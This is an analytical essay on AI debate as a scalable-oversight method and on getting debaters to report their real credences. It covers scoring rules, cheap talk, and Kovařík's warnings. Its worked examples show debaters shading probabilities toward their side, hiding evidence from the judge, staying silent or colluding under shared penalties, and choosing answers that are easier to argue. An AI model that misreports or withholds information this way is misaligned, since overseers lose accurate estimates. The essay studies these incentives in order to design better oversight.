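# Eliciting AI debaters' factual credences separately from their advocacy role

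## Debate between AI systems, and the difference between arguing and believing

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. Two models argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which one won. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models by rewarding the winner over many debates, in the hope that honest arguments would win. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper on the rules such debates should follow, still counts debate among the main approaches to scalable oversight.

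A model trained to win debates is an advocate, which is a problem when someone wants a probability from it. If a debater is asked how likely a new drug is to work, its answer is also a move in a contest it is rewarded for winning. The model may well have a good estimate, but it is hard to get it to report that estimate rather than one that helps it win.

### The debate game

Both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge then picks the debater who said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, so one debater gains only what the other loses.

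Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the choice of a holiday destination. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. The judge leans towards Bali, which sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They follow one line of objection and reply until they reach a point the judge can settle alone, rather than listing every consideration about beaches and weather. Similarly, in the board game Go, a novice cannot tell whether a move is good but can count the score once two strong players have played the game out.

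Debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, a debater who says something false can easily be beaten, and training should push both models to tell the truth persuasively. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings and fail in others. They prove that in an idealised version, with perfect players and a judge who can do only a modest amount of computation, debate can settle any problem in the class PSPACE (roughly, whatever a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes). A judge who checks a single proposed answer can settle only problems in NP, which is presumably a much smaller class. They offer this result as an analogy, since human judges are not algorithms.

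"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment in which two programs, one honest and one lying, argued about which handwritten digit was in a picture. They took turns revealing pixels, six in total, to a simple classifier. The classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the six pixels were random. When the debaters chose the pixels and the liar had to commit to its false answer in advance, the honest program won on 88.9% of the pictures.

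Later experiments with real arguments have given mixed results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited mostly competitive student debaters to argue about short stories that the judges had not read. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% of the time with consultancy, in which they heard from a single expert who defended the wrong answer half the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy.

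In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate obscure scientific and technological developments. Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6%. Weaker models acting as judges mostly showed no comparable gain. GPT-5.2 went from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

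In the original 2018 proposal, debaters choose what to argue and may agree with each other, so the rules don't force anyone to lie. Michael and colleagues assigned the sides instead, as did Carro and colleagues, so one debater in every pair had to defend a falsehood, whatever it believed. Carro and colleagues also told debaters to stick to their assigned line of reasoning, because they expected models trained to be truthful to drift towards a shared position in different words.

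Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, took the opposite approach. One model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic says whether it agrees, and both can win. For three of the five pairs of models they tested, the critic made the judge clearly better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and for the other two it made no difference.

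Letting a debater choose which answer to defend narrows the gap between what it argues and what it believes, but I don't think it closes it. If the reward goes to whoever persuades the judge, a debater does best by picking the answer it can defend most successfully, which is the true answer only when the judge is good enough. I infer this from how the reward works, not from any experiment.

### A congestion charge

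Suppose a city is debating whether to charge drivers who enter the centre at rush hour. Two models argue before the council, Pro for the charge and Con against it. Much of the dispute depends on the factual claim that the charge would cut rush-hour traffic by at least 15% in its first year. Both have read the same evidence from other cities, and both give the claim a probability of 0.30.

We now have four things that are easy to confuse. The stated probabilities and win probabilities below are made-up examples.

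| | Pro | Con |
|---|---|---|
| Side argued | Adopt the charge | Reject the charge |
| Credence in the traffic claim | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Stated probability of the traffic claim | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Win probability | 0.60 | 0.40 |

A councillor learns nothing about traffic from which side a model argues if someone else assigned that side. Pro would make the same case whether its credence, the probability it actually assigns to the claim, was 0.05 or 0.90. A model's stated probability is the number it gives the council. Moving that number away from the credence to help one's side is called shading, and both models are doing it here. A councillor who reads 0.45 and 0.20 will wrongly conclude that the models disagree about traffic.

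The win probability is a debater's estimate of its chance of getting the verdict. Pro might put it at 0.60 because several councillors care about clean air, or because Con argues badly. It is probably the easiest of the four to confuse with the credence, since "how confident are you?" could refer to either. Pro could honestly answer "60%", meaning its chance of winning, and leave the council badly misinformed about traffic.

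The council would want the 0.30 as well as the verdict because whether to adopt the charge depends on values as well as on traffic. One councillor may think a 30% chance of a large reduction is well worth the cost to drivers. Another, who worries about shopkeepers and low-paid commuters, might vote no even at 70%. A verdict of "adopt" combines the factual estimate with somebody else's priorities, so councillors need the estimate separately to apply their own.

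The claim also has to be precise. Stael von Holstein and Matheson (1978), in *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, suggest asking whether a clairvoyant could give the answer without requesting clarification. The traffic claim as worded would fail this test because it doesn't specify which roads and hours count, whether traffic is measured in vehicles or minutes of delay, or what it is compared with. This example assumes that the council has settled these details, since otherwise Pro and Con could honestly state different numbers because they were using different definitions of traffic.

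Irving and colleagues remark that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never revealed. Next year's traffic poses the same problem, because neither model can show it to the council on the day of the debate, and the best available answer is a probability. For arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence, Irving and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated confidence in it. They also warn that people find probabilistic arguments hard to judge and that the idea needs experiments. Under such a rule, debaters state their confidence while trying to win, so it need not match their credence.

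### What it means for a model to have a credence

All this assumes that a language model has a credence to misreport. As a working definition, a model has a credence of 0.30 in a claim if that number accounts well for its answers and choices across different wordings and contexts. For instance, it gives a probability near 0.30 when asked, and it accepts a bet on the claim at odds of three to one but refuses one at two to one. If its answers vary widely with the phrasing, it has no credence in the claim to misreport.

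Capable models seem to pass this test, at least in some domains. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 differently framed prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the hidden culprit in transcripts of the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, some asked for a decision, and some offered a bet at stated odds. Smolin and Wilder then inferred a single degree of belief for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80–95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse.

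Simply asking for a probability measured the inferred belief fairly well, so it may also work with debaters, though none of the three tasks rewarded the model for persuading a judge. Smolin and Wilder also found that beliefs shift while a model reasons. A credence therefore belongs to a model at a particular moment, and Pro's could move from 0.30 to 0.25 after a good argument from Con without any dishonesty.

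Some credences are also less stable than others. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used the internal activity of 12 models to estimate how often a belief survives when the model considers it alongside other propositions that it does not reject. Beliefs about city locations survived more often than beliefs about which drugs treat which conditions (0.88 against 0.71, where 1 would mean always). They then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among beliefs of equal probability, the less stable ones moved more in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject. A belief about a traffic forecast is presumably closer in stability to the drug beliefs than to the city beliefs, so the repeated challenges in a debate may shift it.

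### Experts with a stake

Decision analysts, who help organisations make choices under uncertainty, have long known the human version of this problem as motivational bias. In their manual, Stael von Holstein and Matheson define it as a conscious or unconscious adjustment that a person makes to their answers because of the rewards they expect. For example, a project manager may give a high estimate of performance to keep the funding coming, or a sales manager may give a low forecast so that actual sales will beat it. They distinguish this from cognitive bias, which comes from how a person processes information, such as giving too much weight to whatever they heard last.

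Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, list several motivational biases. The "desirability of options" bias, in which an expert shifts probabilities in favour of a preferred choice, fits Pro best. They concede that the evidence for this bias is only anecdotal, though they regard all motivational biases as hard to correct.

The standard advice is to elicit probabilities separately from preferences. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt describe a procedure in which experts typically estimate what each option would do, while decision-makers weight each consequence by how much it matters. They also recommend consulting several experts with different points of view and testing a stated estimate by offering hypothetical bets on it.

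*Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein, 1975) recommended a structured interview with a trained interviewer, and the 1978 manual describes one in detail. It begins with an open talk about what the expert stands to gain or lose, before anyone mentions a number. In the sample session, a man named Ed is reluctant to bet that a new product will sell fewer than 800 units. He explains that he wouldn't mind such a low target but doubts that management would then approve the programme. The interviewer tells him to imagine that he has moved to another part of the company and is only watching. Ed then settles on a chance of about 20%.

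Honesty is harder to judge after the fact. Stael von Holstein and Matheson point out that a bias in the record could be motivational, cognitive or both, and that without further information nobody can tell which. If Pro says 0.45 and traffic barely falls, the council cannot tell whether Pro deliberately skewed its number, judged the evidence badly, or was unlucky.

### Paying for accuracy

One remedy on the analysts' list is to pay for accuracy once the truth is known. Say the city adopts the charge and counts the cars for a year. Let r be the probability that a forecaster stated, and let y be 1 if traffic fell by at least 15% and 0 if it did not. The Brier score, written so that higher is better, is

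S = 1 − (r − y)²

If a forecaster whose credence in a claim is 0.30 states 0.30, it scores 0.51 when the claim comes true and 0.91 when it does not. Given its credence, its expected score is 0.30 × 0.51 + 0.70 × 0.91 = 0.79. If it states 0.50, it scores 0.75 either way. Exaggerating to 0.50 therefore lowers its expected score by 0.04, as does understating to 0.10.

The general pattern is easy to see with the credence written as p. The expected score works out to

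1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

The forecaster controls only the last term, the squared distance between what it says and what it believes, so it does best by saying what it believes. An accuracy score is a proper scoring rule if its expected value is highest when the forecaster states its credence.

Many reasonable-looking scores lack this property. Suppose the city paid 1 − |r − y|, based on the plain distance. The same forecaster would expect to earn 0.58 by honestly reporting 0.30 and 0.70 by reporting 0, so the score would reward it for reporting certainty when it had doubts.

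Proper scoring has already appeared in debate experiments, but for the judge. Michael and colleagues scored their judges by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, another proper rule, minus a small penalty for each extra round. They scored each debater by the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to that debater's side. The judge therefore did best by reporting a real credence, while the debaters did best by moving it. (Those debater scores pull in opposite directions but are not strictly zero-sum: they add up to −2 when the judge ends at 50–50 and to about −3.5 when the judge ends at 90–10.)

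The guarantee that honesty is the best strategy holds only when the forecaster has nothing else to gain or lose. Stael von Holstein and Matheson doubted that scoring rules would reduce motivational bias much in practice, because the bias usually comes from a much stronger reward elsewhere in the organisation. The council's verdict gives Pro a reward of that kind, and an accuracy score would have to compete with it.

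## How a stake in the verdict distorts a stated probability

How far a debater shifts its stated probability toward its own side depends on how much the number helps it win and how heavily inaccuracy is penalized.

### The best number to state

Suppose Pro earns V if it wins the verdict and nothing if it loses. Its stated probability r affects its chances, so write its chance of winning as W(r), with everything else in the debate held fixed. Suppose too that the city will eventually learn whether the traffic claim was true, whatever the council decides, and will then pay Pro L times its Brier score. If Pro's credence is p, its expected reward is

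V·W(r) + L·[1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²]

Raising r a little increases the first part at the rate V·W′(r), where the slope W′(r) is the gain in Pro's chance of winning per unit of stated probability. Once r is above p, raising it also reduces the second part at the rate 2L(r − p). Pro should stop where the two rates are equal, which gives

r = p + V·W′(r) / (2L)

If p = 0.30, V = 1 and the slope is a constant 0.4, adding 0.10 to the stated probability adds four percentage points to Pro's chance of winning. With L = 1, Pro does best by stating 0.50. Con's chance of winning falls as its stated probability rises, so its slope is −0.4 and it does best by stating 0.10. With L = 10, Pro does best by stating 0.32 and Con by stating 0.28. These figures only illustrate the formula, and the slope of 0.4 is invented.

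Pro stops at 0.50 because the penalty grows with the square of the distance from 0.30. Moving from 0.30 to 0.50 raises its chance of winning by 0.08 and lowers its accuracy score by 0.04. Moving from 0.30 to 0.70 would raise its chance of winning by 0.16, but would also lower its accuracy score by 0.16. The first small step away from 0.30 barely lowers the score, so a larger L shrinks the shading but never quite removes it. The city would need L = 20 to reduce the shading to 0.01 in this example.

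Accounting researchers use nearly the same model for company managers. In *Costly misreporting* (2025), a set of teaching slides from Duke University, a manager privately knows that a firm is worth v, reports v + b, and wants a high share price. The manager's penalty for lying is ½cb², which is squared like the penalty in the Brier score, with c in place of 2L.

The council can undo the shading by averaging the two stated probabilities only when both sides shade equally. The average of 0.50 and 0.10 is 0.30, and so is the average of 0.32 and 0.28. But if Con's number moves the council half as much as Pro's does, Con states 0.20 when L = 1, and the average is 0.35. Averaging also fails near the ends of the scale. If both credences were 0.05, Pro would state 0.25, while Con would like to state −0.15 but could go no lower than 0. The average would be 0.125, two and a half times what either believes.

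A council that knew V, L and the slope could instead subtract the shading from each number. It would know V and L if it had set the rewards, but the slope depends on who is listening and what they already think. Nguyen (2015), in *Reporting Bias*, summarises a model by Fischer and Verrecchia in which investors cannot perfectly adjust for a manager's bias because they don't observe the manager's objective. Subtracting the shading also penalises an honest debater. If the council subtracts 0.20 from whatever Pro states, and Pro honestly states 0.30, the council will conclude that Pro believes 0.10.

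### When an inaccurate number costs nothing

If L = 0, Pro states whichever number gives it the best chance of winning. If a higher number always improves that chance, Pro states 1, whatever its credence.

Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it does not itself affect the sender's payoff. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain it with a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, and a firm, Rayco, which does not. Rayco has one demanding job and one undemanding job. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she tells the truth and Rayco can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays more, she claims high ability either way. Her claim then gives Rayco no information about her ability, so Rayco does best to rely on what it believed before she spoke.

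With no accuracy score, Pro is like the Sally who wants the demanding job regardless. If two different numbers from Pro would leave the council with different beliefs about traffic, and a stronger belief always improved Pro's chances, Pro would always state the more favourable number. A council that understood this would learn nothing from the number, so its belief would not change. Wolitzky (2024), in lecture slides also called *Cheap Talk*, lists a speaker who always wants the same action among the cases where every equilibrium is uninformative. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither party gains by changing alone.

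*Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) studies speakers who care only about what the listener does, such as lawyers who want favourable rulings. In one example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, exactly one of which is good. The lawmaker initially considers each reform equally likely to be the good one, and will pass a reform only if at least 75% confident in it. The think tank values the second reform at 2, the first at 1 and the status quo at 0. If the lawmaker always followed its advice, the think tank would always recommend the second reform.

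There is nevertheless an equilibrium in which the lawmaker learns something. The think tank recommends the second reform whenever it is good, and also a third of the time when it is bad. After hearing this recommendation, the lawmaker is exactly 75% confident that the reform is good and passes it half the time. Both recommendations are then worth 1 to the think tank, so it has no reason to prefer one. This cannot happen when the judge weighs a single claim and every rise in the judge's belief helps the debater, because two messages that left the judge with different beliefs would be worth different amounts to the debater.

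A debater with a stake in the verdict may still be able to make credible comparisons between probabilities. Wolitzky describes a seller who gains equally from selling either of two products. The seller can credibly tell a buyer which is better, and in his example this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. In the same way, the council might believe Pro if it said the charge was more likely to clean the air than to speed up the buses, even though the council should ignore Pro's probability for either effect. But Wolitzky questions how robust such equilibria are, because a slight preference for selling one product could determine what the seller says.

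Having two speakers doesn't necessarily help. In one scheme in Wolitzky's slides, the listener gets the truth from two biased advisers by threatening to take an action that is the worst possible for each of them if their reports disagree. A zero-sum debate rules out this threat because the worst outcome for one debater is the best for the other.

Pro's bare number is cheap talk, but some of Pro's other statements can be checked. If Pro cites a traffic count that the council can look up, the citation is informative even though Pro chose it to win. Farrell and Rabin also remark that people seem to lie less than game theory implies. A model that has learned to be truthful may do the same at first, but training that rewards only verdicts would presumably weaken the habit.

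### A stake in the event and a stake in the decision

An expert's outside interests can distort their stated probability even when nobody will act on it. Kadane and Winkler's *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999) analyses this problem and compares three ways of eliciting a probability: offering lotteries, applying a scoring rule, and trading promissory notes that pay out if the event happens.

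Lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes all recover an expert's credence when the expert values every extra pound equally, even if the expert has an outside stake in the event. When the value of an extra pound depends on how rich the expert already is, an outside stake can distort all three methods. Kadane and Winkler therefore state a no-stakes condition, under which the expert has nothing else to gain or lose from the event. When that condition holds, lotteries recover the credence, but scoring rules and promissory notes do so only in the limit, as the payments shrink towards zero.

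Suppose the owner of a city-centre car park also gives the traffic claim a probability of 0.30. The owner will have £1 million if traffic falls and £3 million if it doesn't, values each doubling of wealth equally, and can earn up to £1 million more from the Brier score. The owner does best by stating about 0.48. Overstating the probability acts as insurance, because a higher number pays more if traffic falls, which is when the owner will need the money.

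Shrinking the payment towards zero would make this worse, raising the owner's best number to about 0.56. The probability theorist Bruno de Finetti argued that small payments make it safe to ignore how an expert values money. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, replied that the expert's fortune must also be independent of the event.

A debater has a different reason to shade its number. Training usually aims for the highest average reward, which means valuing every unit of reward equally. If Pro merely gained or lost when traffic fell, its best number would still be 0.30, because the number it states can't change the traffic. But that number can change the verdict, so Pro shades it even though it has no need for insurance.

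*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers forecasters who have a stake in the decision their forecast informs. In one example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park, or rent a banquet hall if the forecast chance of rain is above some threshold. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Under an ordinary scoring rule, the forecaster still has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain when doing so would change the mayor's decision.

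A threshold like the mayor's can make Pro shade its number much more than a steady slope does. Suppose the council will adopt the charge if Pro's number reaches 0.50 and reject it otherwise. Stating 0.50 instead of its honest 0.30 gains Pro a certain win worth 1 and loses it 0.04L. With L = 10 the loss is only 0.4, so Pro states 0.50, compared with 0.32 under the steady slope. Pro does better by stating 0.30 only when L exceeds 25.

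Boutilier's remedy is a compensation rule that deducts from the expert's pay whatever the decision is worth to the expert. The forecaster would lose the value of her relative's booking each time the mayor rented the hall, so a proper score would again make honest forecasting her best strategy. He proves that any payment that makes honesty optimal must include this deduction. If the decision-maker knows the stake only roughly, the expert may still misreport, but by a limited amount. For a smooth score, this limit grows with the square root of the uncertainty about the stake and shrinks as the score becomes more sharply curved.

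The people who train a debater set V themselves, so they know the stake better than the mayor does. But deducting V from the winner's reward would cancel the incentive to win the verdict. Pro would state 0.30 and have no reason to argue well. The mayor loses nothing by cancelling the stake of Boutilier's forecaster, because she only has to forecast, but a debate needs the stake to motivate good arguments.

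### Forecasts that determine the decision

The calculations so far assume that the city learns the truth about the traffic claim whatever the council decides. But if the council rejects the charge, nobody will find out how it would have affected traffic. This is a problem even for a forecaster with no stake in the verdict.

Suppose the council is choosing between the charge and new bus lanes. A neutral forecaster believes the charge has a 0.50 probability of meeting the traffic target and the bus lanes 0.10. The council will adopt whichever option has the higher stated probability and pay the forecaster the Brier score for that option alone. If the forecaster is honest, the council adopts the charge and the forecaster expects to score 0.75. If it instead states 0.05 for the charge and 0.10 for the bus lanes, the council builds the bus lanes and the forecaster expects to score 0.91. The forecaster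 therefore expects to earn more by misreporting, even though this leads the council to choose the option that will probably miss the target.

Othman and Sandholm proved the general result in 2010, showing that no symmetric scoring rule gives a forecaster the right incentives when the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats success and failure alike, so it gives the same score for correctly predicting a sure failure as for correctly predicting a sure success. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), a theoretical paper on rewarding advice given in ordinary language, calls this a known boundary and lists several ways around it, including Boutilier's deduction, scoring the forecast on something observable before the decision, and choosing among the options partly at random.

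To randomise, the council adopts the option with the better forecast 98% of the time and the other option 2% of the time. It then divides the score by the probability of choosing the option it took, so a forecast for the less favoured option counts fifty times as much when the council can check it. On average, every forecast receives its full score, and honesty is again optimal. The drawback is that the council will sometimes build bus lanes that it expects to fail.

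In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider paying an expert whose recommendation the decision-maker always follows. They prove that payments can strictly reward honesty only about which option is best and how much the decision-maker should expect to gain from it overall. Rewarding any other prediction would tempt the expert to recommend whatever is easiest to predict. The payments that do reward this honesty are equivalent to giving or selling the expert shares in the project.

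If success means only that traffic falls by 15%, a single figure for the expected gain also determines the probability. But if success combines traffic, air quality and the health of local shops, the expert has a strict incentive to reveal the combined value but no strict incentive to reveal the 0.30 that councillors need.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also conclude that, when there are several experts, none of them can be allowed to profit from the project's failure. This conflicts with a zero-sum debate, because any payment that gives Pro more when the charge succeeds must give Con less. Their result covers experts whose private information could point to any conclusion, so it may not apply to two copies of a model that have read the same evidence. Hudson (2024) shows in *Joint Scoring Rules* that zero-sum competition over accuracy can remove forecasters' incentive to steer the decision, but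 those forecasters are not also competing for a verdict.

If the city can score the traffic claim only when it adopts the charge, adding a constant to the score changes the debater's incentives. Under the rule 1 − (r − y)², an honest debater with a credence of 0.30 expects 0.79L if the council adopts the charge and nothing if it doesn't, so the score rewards adoption. The rule −(r − y)² is just as proper for an ordinary forecast, but under it the same debater expects to lose 0.21L on adoption, so the score rewards rejection. The shading formula therefore applies cleanly only to checkable claims, whose truth the city will learn whichever side wins.

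### Three questions for every design

Any proposal for getting honest probabilities out of a debate has to answer three questions:

1. Does a debater have a reason to shade its stated probability?
2. Do the two debaters' rewards always add up to the same total?
3. Does each debater still gain by exposing the other's errors?

When Pro and Con each earn V for winning plus L times their own Brier score, each has a reason to shade its stated probability toward its own side, and each can still win the verdict by exposing the other's errors. But their combined payoff is not constant, so both can lose by shading. With L = 1, shading lowers each debater's accuracy score by 0.04, and because they shade equally, neither becomes more likely to win. Both would do better if both stated 0.30. That shared interest in high scores would suit the council, but it could also lead the debaters to avoid claims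 that are hard to predict.

A constant total doesn't guarantee that debaters will look for each other's errors. One debater loses whatever the other gains, but the constant total doesn't determine what a debater has to do to gain. If the city paid Pro and Con the same flat fee, the total would be constant and neither would have any reason to find fault with the other.

A real contest can have the same defect. Suppose the city drops the verdict reward and instead rewards each debater with its own Brier score minus the other's, so the two rewards add up to zero. Con states 0.30. Pro is about to state 0.60 because it has overlooked a study, and Con has noticed. Con expects to finish 0.09 ahead if it keeps quiet, but if it mentions the study, Pro will correct its number to 0.30 and the lead will disappear. Con therefore does best to say nothing, and the council doesn't learn about the study.

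## The case for leaving debaters as pure advocates

Con withheld the study because the city rewarded it for giving a more accurate probability than Pro. The simplest fix is to stop asking debaters for probabilities. Pro and Con would only argue, and the council would hear them and estimate any probability the city needs.

Pro's credence of 0.30 must rest on some evidence. If that evidence is the records of other cities, Pro will cite the ones that favour the charge and Con will cite the ones that don't, since each gains by bringing up whatever the other leaves out. By the end the council has heard everything behind the 0.30, and if it weighs the evidence properly it will reach the same number, so hearing what Pro privately believes would add nothing. The models also don't have to be honest under this arrangement, only try to win. And Con can attack an argument, but it can do little with a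 number whose grounds Pro doesn't disclose.

### Kovařík's warning about shared losses

Asking debaters for their credences could be harmful as well as redundant if it changes their rewards. In *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, Vojtěch Kovařík (2020) argued that well-meant changes to the rewards can do real damage.

He starts with a single powerful system that pursues whatever reward it gets, and a person who rewards it for answers they like. The person will struggle to tell a good answer from an excellent one, and the system will produce answers that look good, including some with hidden flaws. Debate eases both problems, because people find it easier to compare two answers than to score one, and because a second copy of the system earns its reward by exposing flaws in the first copy's answers.

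Kovařík worries about rules that would improve an ordinary discussion, such as penalising both sides when a debate ends inconclusively. He imagines a debater who has spotted a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in its opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, with a 10% risk of confusing the judge. The debater will speak up if confusion leads to a draw, but does better to stay silent if it means that both sides lose.

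He doesn't give the starting odds. Suppose they are even, a win is worth 1 and a draw 0.5, and the 5% means five percentage points on the chance of winning when the judge isn't confused. The debater's expected reward is then:

| | Stays silent | Points out the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion is a draw | 0.50 | 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545 |
| Confusion means both lose | 0.50 | 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495 |

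The two rewards still add up to 1 when confusion counts as a draw, but if confusion reduces both debaters' rewards, the expected total falls to 0.90 and the debater takes part of the loss.

The margin is small, and the result reverses if the five points already allowed for the confusion. The debater would then win 55% of the time by speaking, and so would speak unless the judge punished confusion more harshly than an ordinary loss. A shared penalty therefore silences a debater only when the gain from exposing a flaw is small compared with the risk of confusion, which is probably common for flaws that are hard to explain.

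The shared penalty is meant to discourage a losing debater from confusing the judge. If confusion counted as a draw, a debater that expected to lose nine times in ten would benefit from it. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, mention that a losing player might deliberately complicate the game. They also describe the opposite danger, that debaters who share rewards could agree not to tell on each other.

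Giving debaters opposed rewards doesn't guarantee that they will oppose each other. In the discussion of his post, Kovařík granted that if you think something is chocolate and your enemy thinks it is poison, you will both be happy if you eat it. Similarly, two debaters who disagree about what will sway a judge could both welcome the same misleading argument. He expected this to be rare between copies of one model.

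### Which designs the warning covers

The warning applies to designs that make the debaters' total reward vary. Suppose the city gives a reward of 1 for winning the verdict and subtracts each debater's squared error on every claim that comes up. Con could raise a damaging point about bus capacity, but thinks it only 50% likely to prove true. Raising it would increase Con's chance of winning by five percentage points, worth 0.05, but the expected error would reduce its reward by 0.25, so Con leaves the point out.

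This problem doesn't arise when researchers ask a model for a probability before it has a side, ask a separate model, or read a model's internal activity, provided that nobody feeds the number back into the rewards. The warning also doesn't apply to cross-examination if the rewards still depend only on the verdict. Rewarding each debater with its own Brier score minus the other's also keeps the total reward constant, but that reward made Con hide the study.

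Stating probabilities can even be part of a zero-sum contest. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one debater, Alice, breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other, Bob, only assigns them probabilities. Alice says whether each number is too high, too low or about right, and chooses which smaller claim to pursue. Suppose Bob says 0.30 in the last round and Alice calls it too low. Alice gains 0.70 from Bob if the judge finds the claim true, and loses 0.30 to him if the judge finds it false. If such claims are true 30% of the time, Alice expects to gain nothing by objecting. Bob therefore has a reason to state accurate numbers, but only because the judge can settle the last claim immediately, which the council can't do with next year's traffic.

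### When a pure contest finds the truth

The case for pure advocacy also depends on the contest producing good answers. Kovařík and Carey study this with what they call debate games. Both debaters see the true state of the world, choose answers to a question at the same time, and then take turns arguing. The judge may check one fact, then assigns zero-sum rewards and adopts the answer of the debater who earned more.

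Feature debate is a simple version of debate that has been solved. It models the world as a long list of features, and each argument truthfully reveals one of them. A debater would gain nothing by lying, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check. The judge hears N arguments from each side, starts with the right prior probabilities and updates correctly, except that it ignores the debaters' motives for choosing those arguments.

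The answers can be probabilities. If Pro answers a, Con answers b and the judge ends up believing j, Pro earns

|j − b| − |j − a|

and Con earns the opposite. Say Pro answers 0.45, Con answers 0.20 and the council ends at 0.30. Pro loses 0.05 and Con gains it. Each debater does best by predicting where the judge will end up, so its answer matches its credence only if the judge ends up in the right place.

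Kovařík and Carey prove that the judge reaches the correct answer whenever it depends on no more features than each debater can reveal, because either debater can then reveal all of them. Debate can fail with just one more feature. For example, if a claim is true only when eleven unlikely conditions all hold, and each side gets ten arguments, an honest debater can't establish all eleven, and the opponent wins by arguing about something else.

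The result is exact for independent pieces of evidence. Each piece multiplies the judge's odds by some factor, and each debater presents its N strongest. Suppose the council starts at 0.30, which is odds of 3 to 7. Pro has two studies that each multiply the odds by four, and Con has four studies that each halve them. Together the six studies cancel out, so the right answer is still 0.30. But if each side may present only two, the odds become 3/7 × 16 ÷ 4 = 12/7 and the council ends at 0.63. Both debaters know that the full evidence supports 0.30, but each does best by answering 0.63. If each side could present up to four studies, both would do best by answering 0.30.

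Kovařík and Carey suggest detecting debates that have gone wrong by checking whether swapping who argues first would change the rewards much. That check would miss this case, because the council ends at 0.63 in either order.

In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) let the judge announce in advance how it will pick the winner. In their example, a politician wants to know whether past rises in the minimum wage mostly went with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 rises, 32 support one side and 8 the other, but the politician doesn't know which side has the 32. Two biased economists, who know every case, must each submit four that support their side, and the politician checks all eight. Both can find four, so the politician can't tell which side has the 32 just from their doing so. If the politician announces a preference for cases from countries with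 seven-letter names, however, the economist with 32 cases can more easily find four that fit, so a better fit is evidence of having more cases.

The rule randomly marks about 0.45% of all sets of four cases as favoured, separately for each economist. The better-supported economist can form 35,960 sets, of which about 162 are favoured, while the other can form 70 and usually has no favoured ones. A favoured set beats an ordinary one, and the politician decides at random beforehand which favoured sets beat which. The better-supported economist wins at least 99.99% of the time. If neither economist knows what cases the other has, the politician can instead rank all the sets at random and reward whoever presents the higher-ranked one, and the better-supported economist still wins about 99.8% of the time.

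These figures hold only if the judge can verify the arguments and sticks to the announced rule. The contest also shows only which side has more cases. The politician can infer that the split is 80–20 because the example allows no other split. If 21 to 19 had also been possible, the politician would have learned much less about the proportion from knowing who won.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* offers a stronger guarantee, under which honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Alice supports a claim with smaller claims, and Bob either shows that her argument is too fragile or picks one of them to dispute. Suppose the claim is true if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If most don't, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, so Bob will catch her at least a quarter of the time by picking at random from her two-thirds.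 If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support it, she loses because a single mistake could overturn her conclusion. If her argument isn't fragile, they debate the claim Bob picked in the same way, moving to ever smaller claims until a human can settle one. The proof assumes that the human settles it correctly.

### How much rests on the judge

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists requirements for debate, including good human input and a way to handle arguments too complex for either side to refute. Several theoretical results show what can happen when the judge isn't good enough.

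*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) considers debaters who know which of two answers is right, want the judge to pick theirs, and care very slightly whether the judge ends up right. With two debaters and enough rounds, both give whichever answer is slightly easier to argue for, regardless of whether they would rather the judge were right or wrong. Adding a third debater reverses which answer they give.

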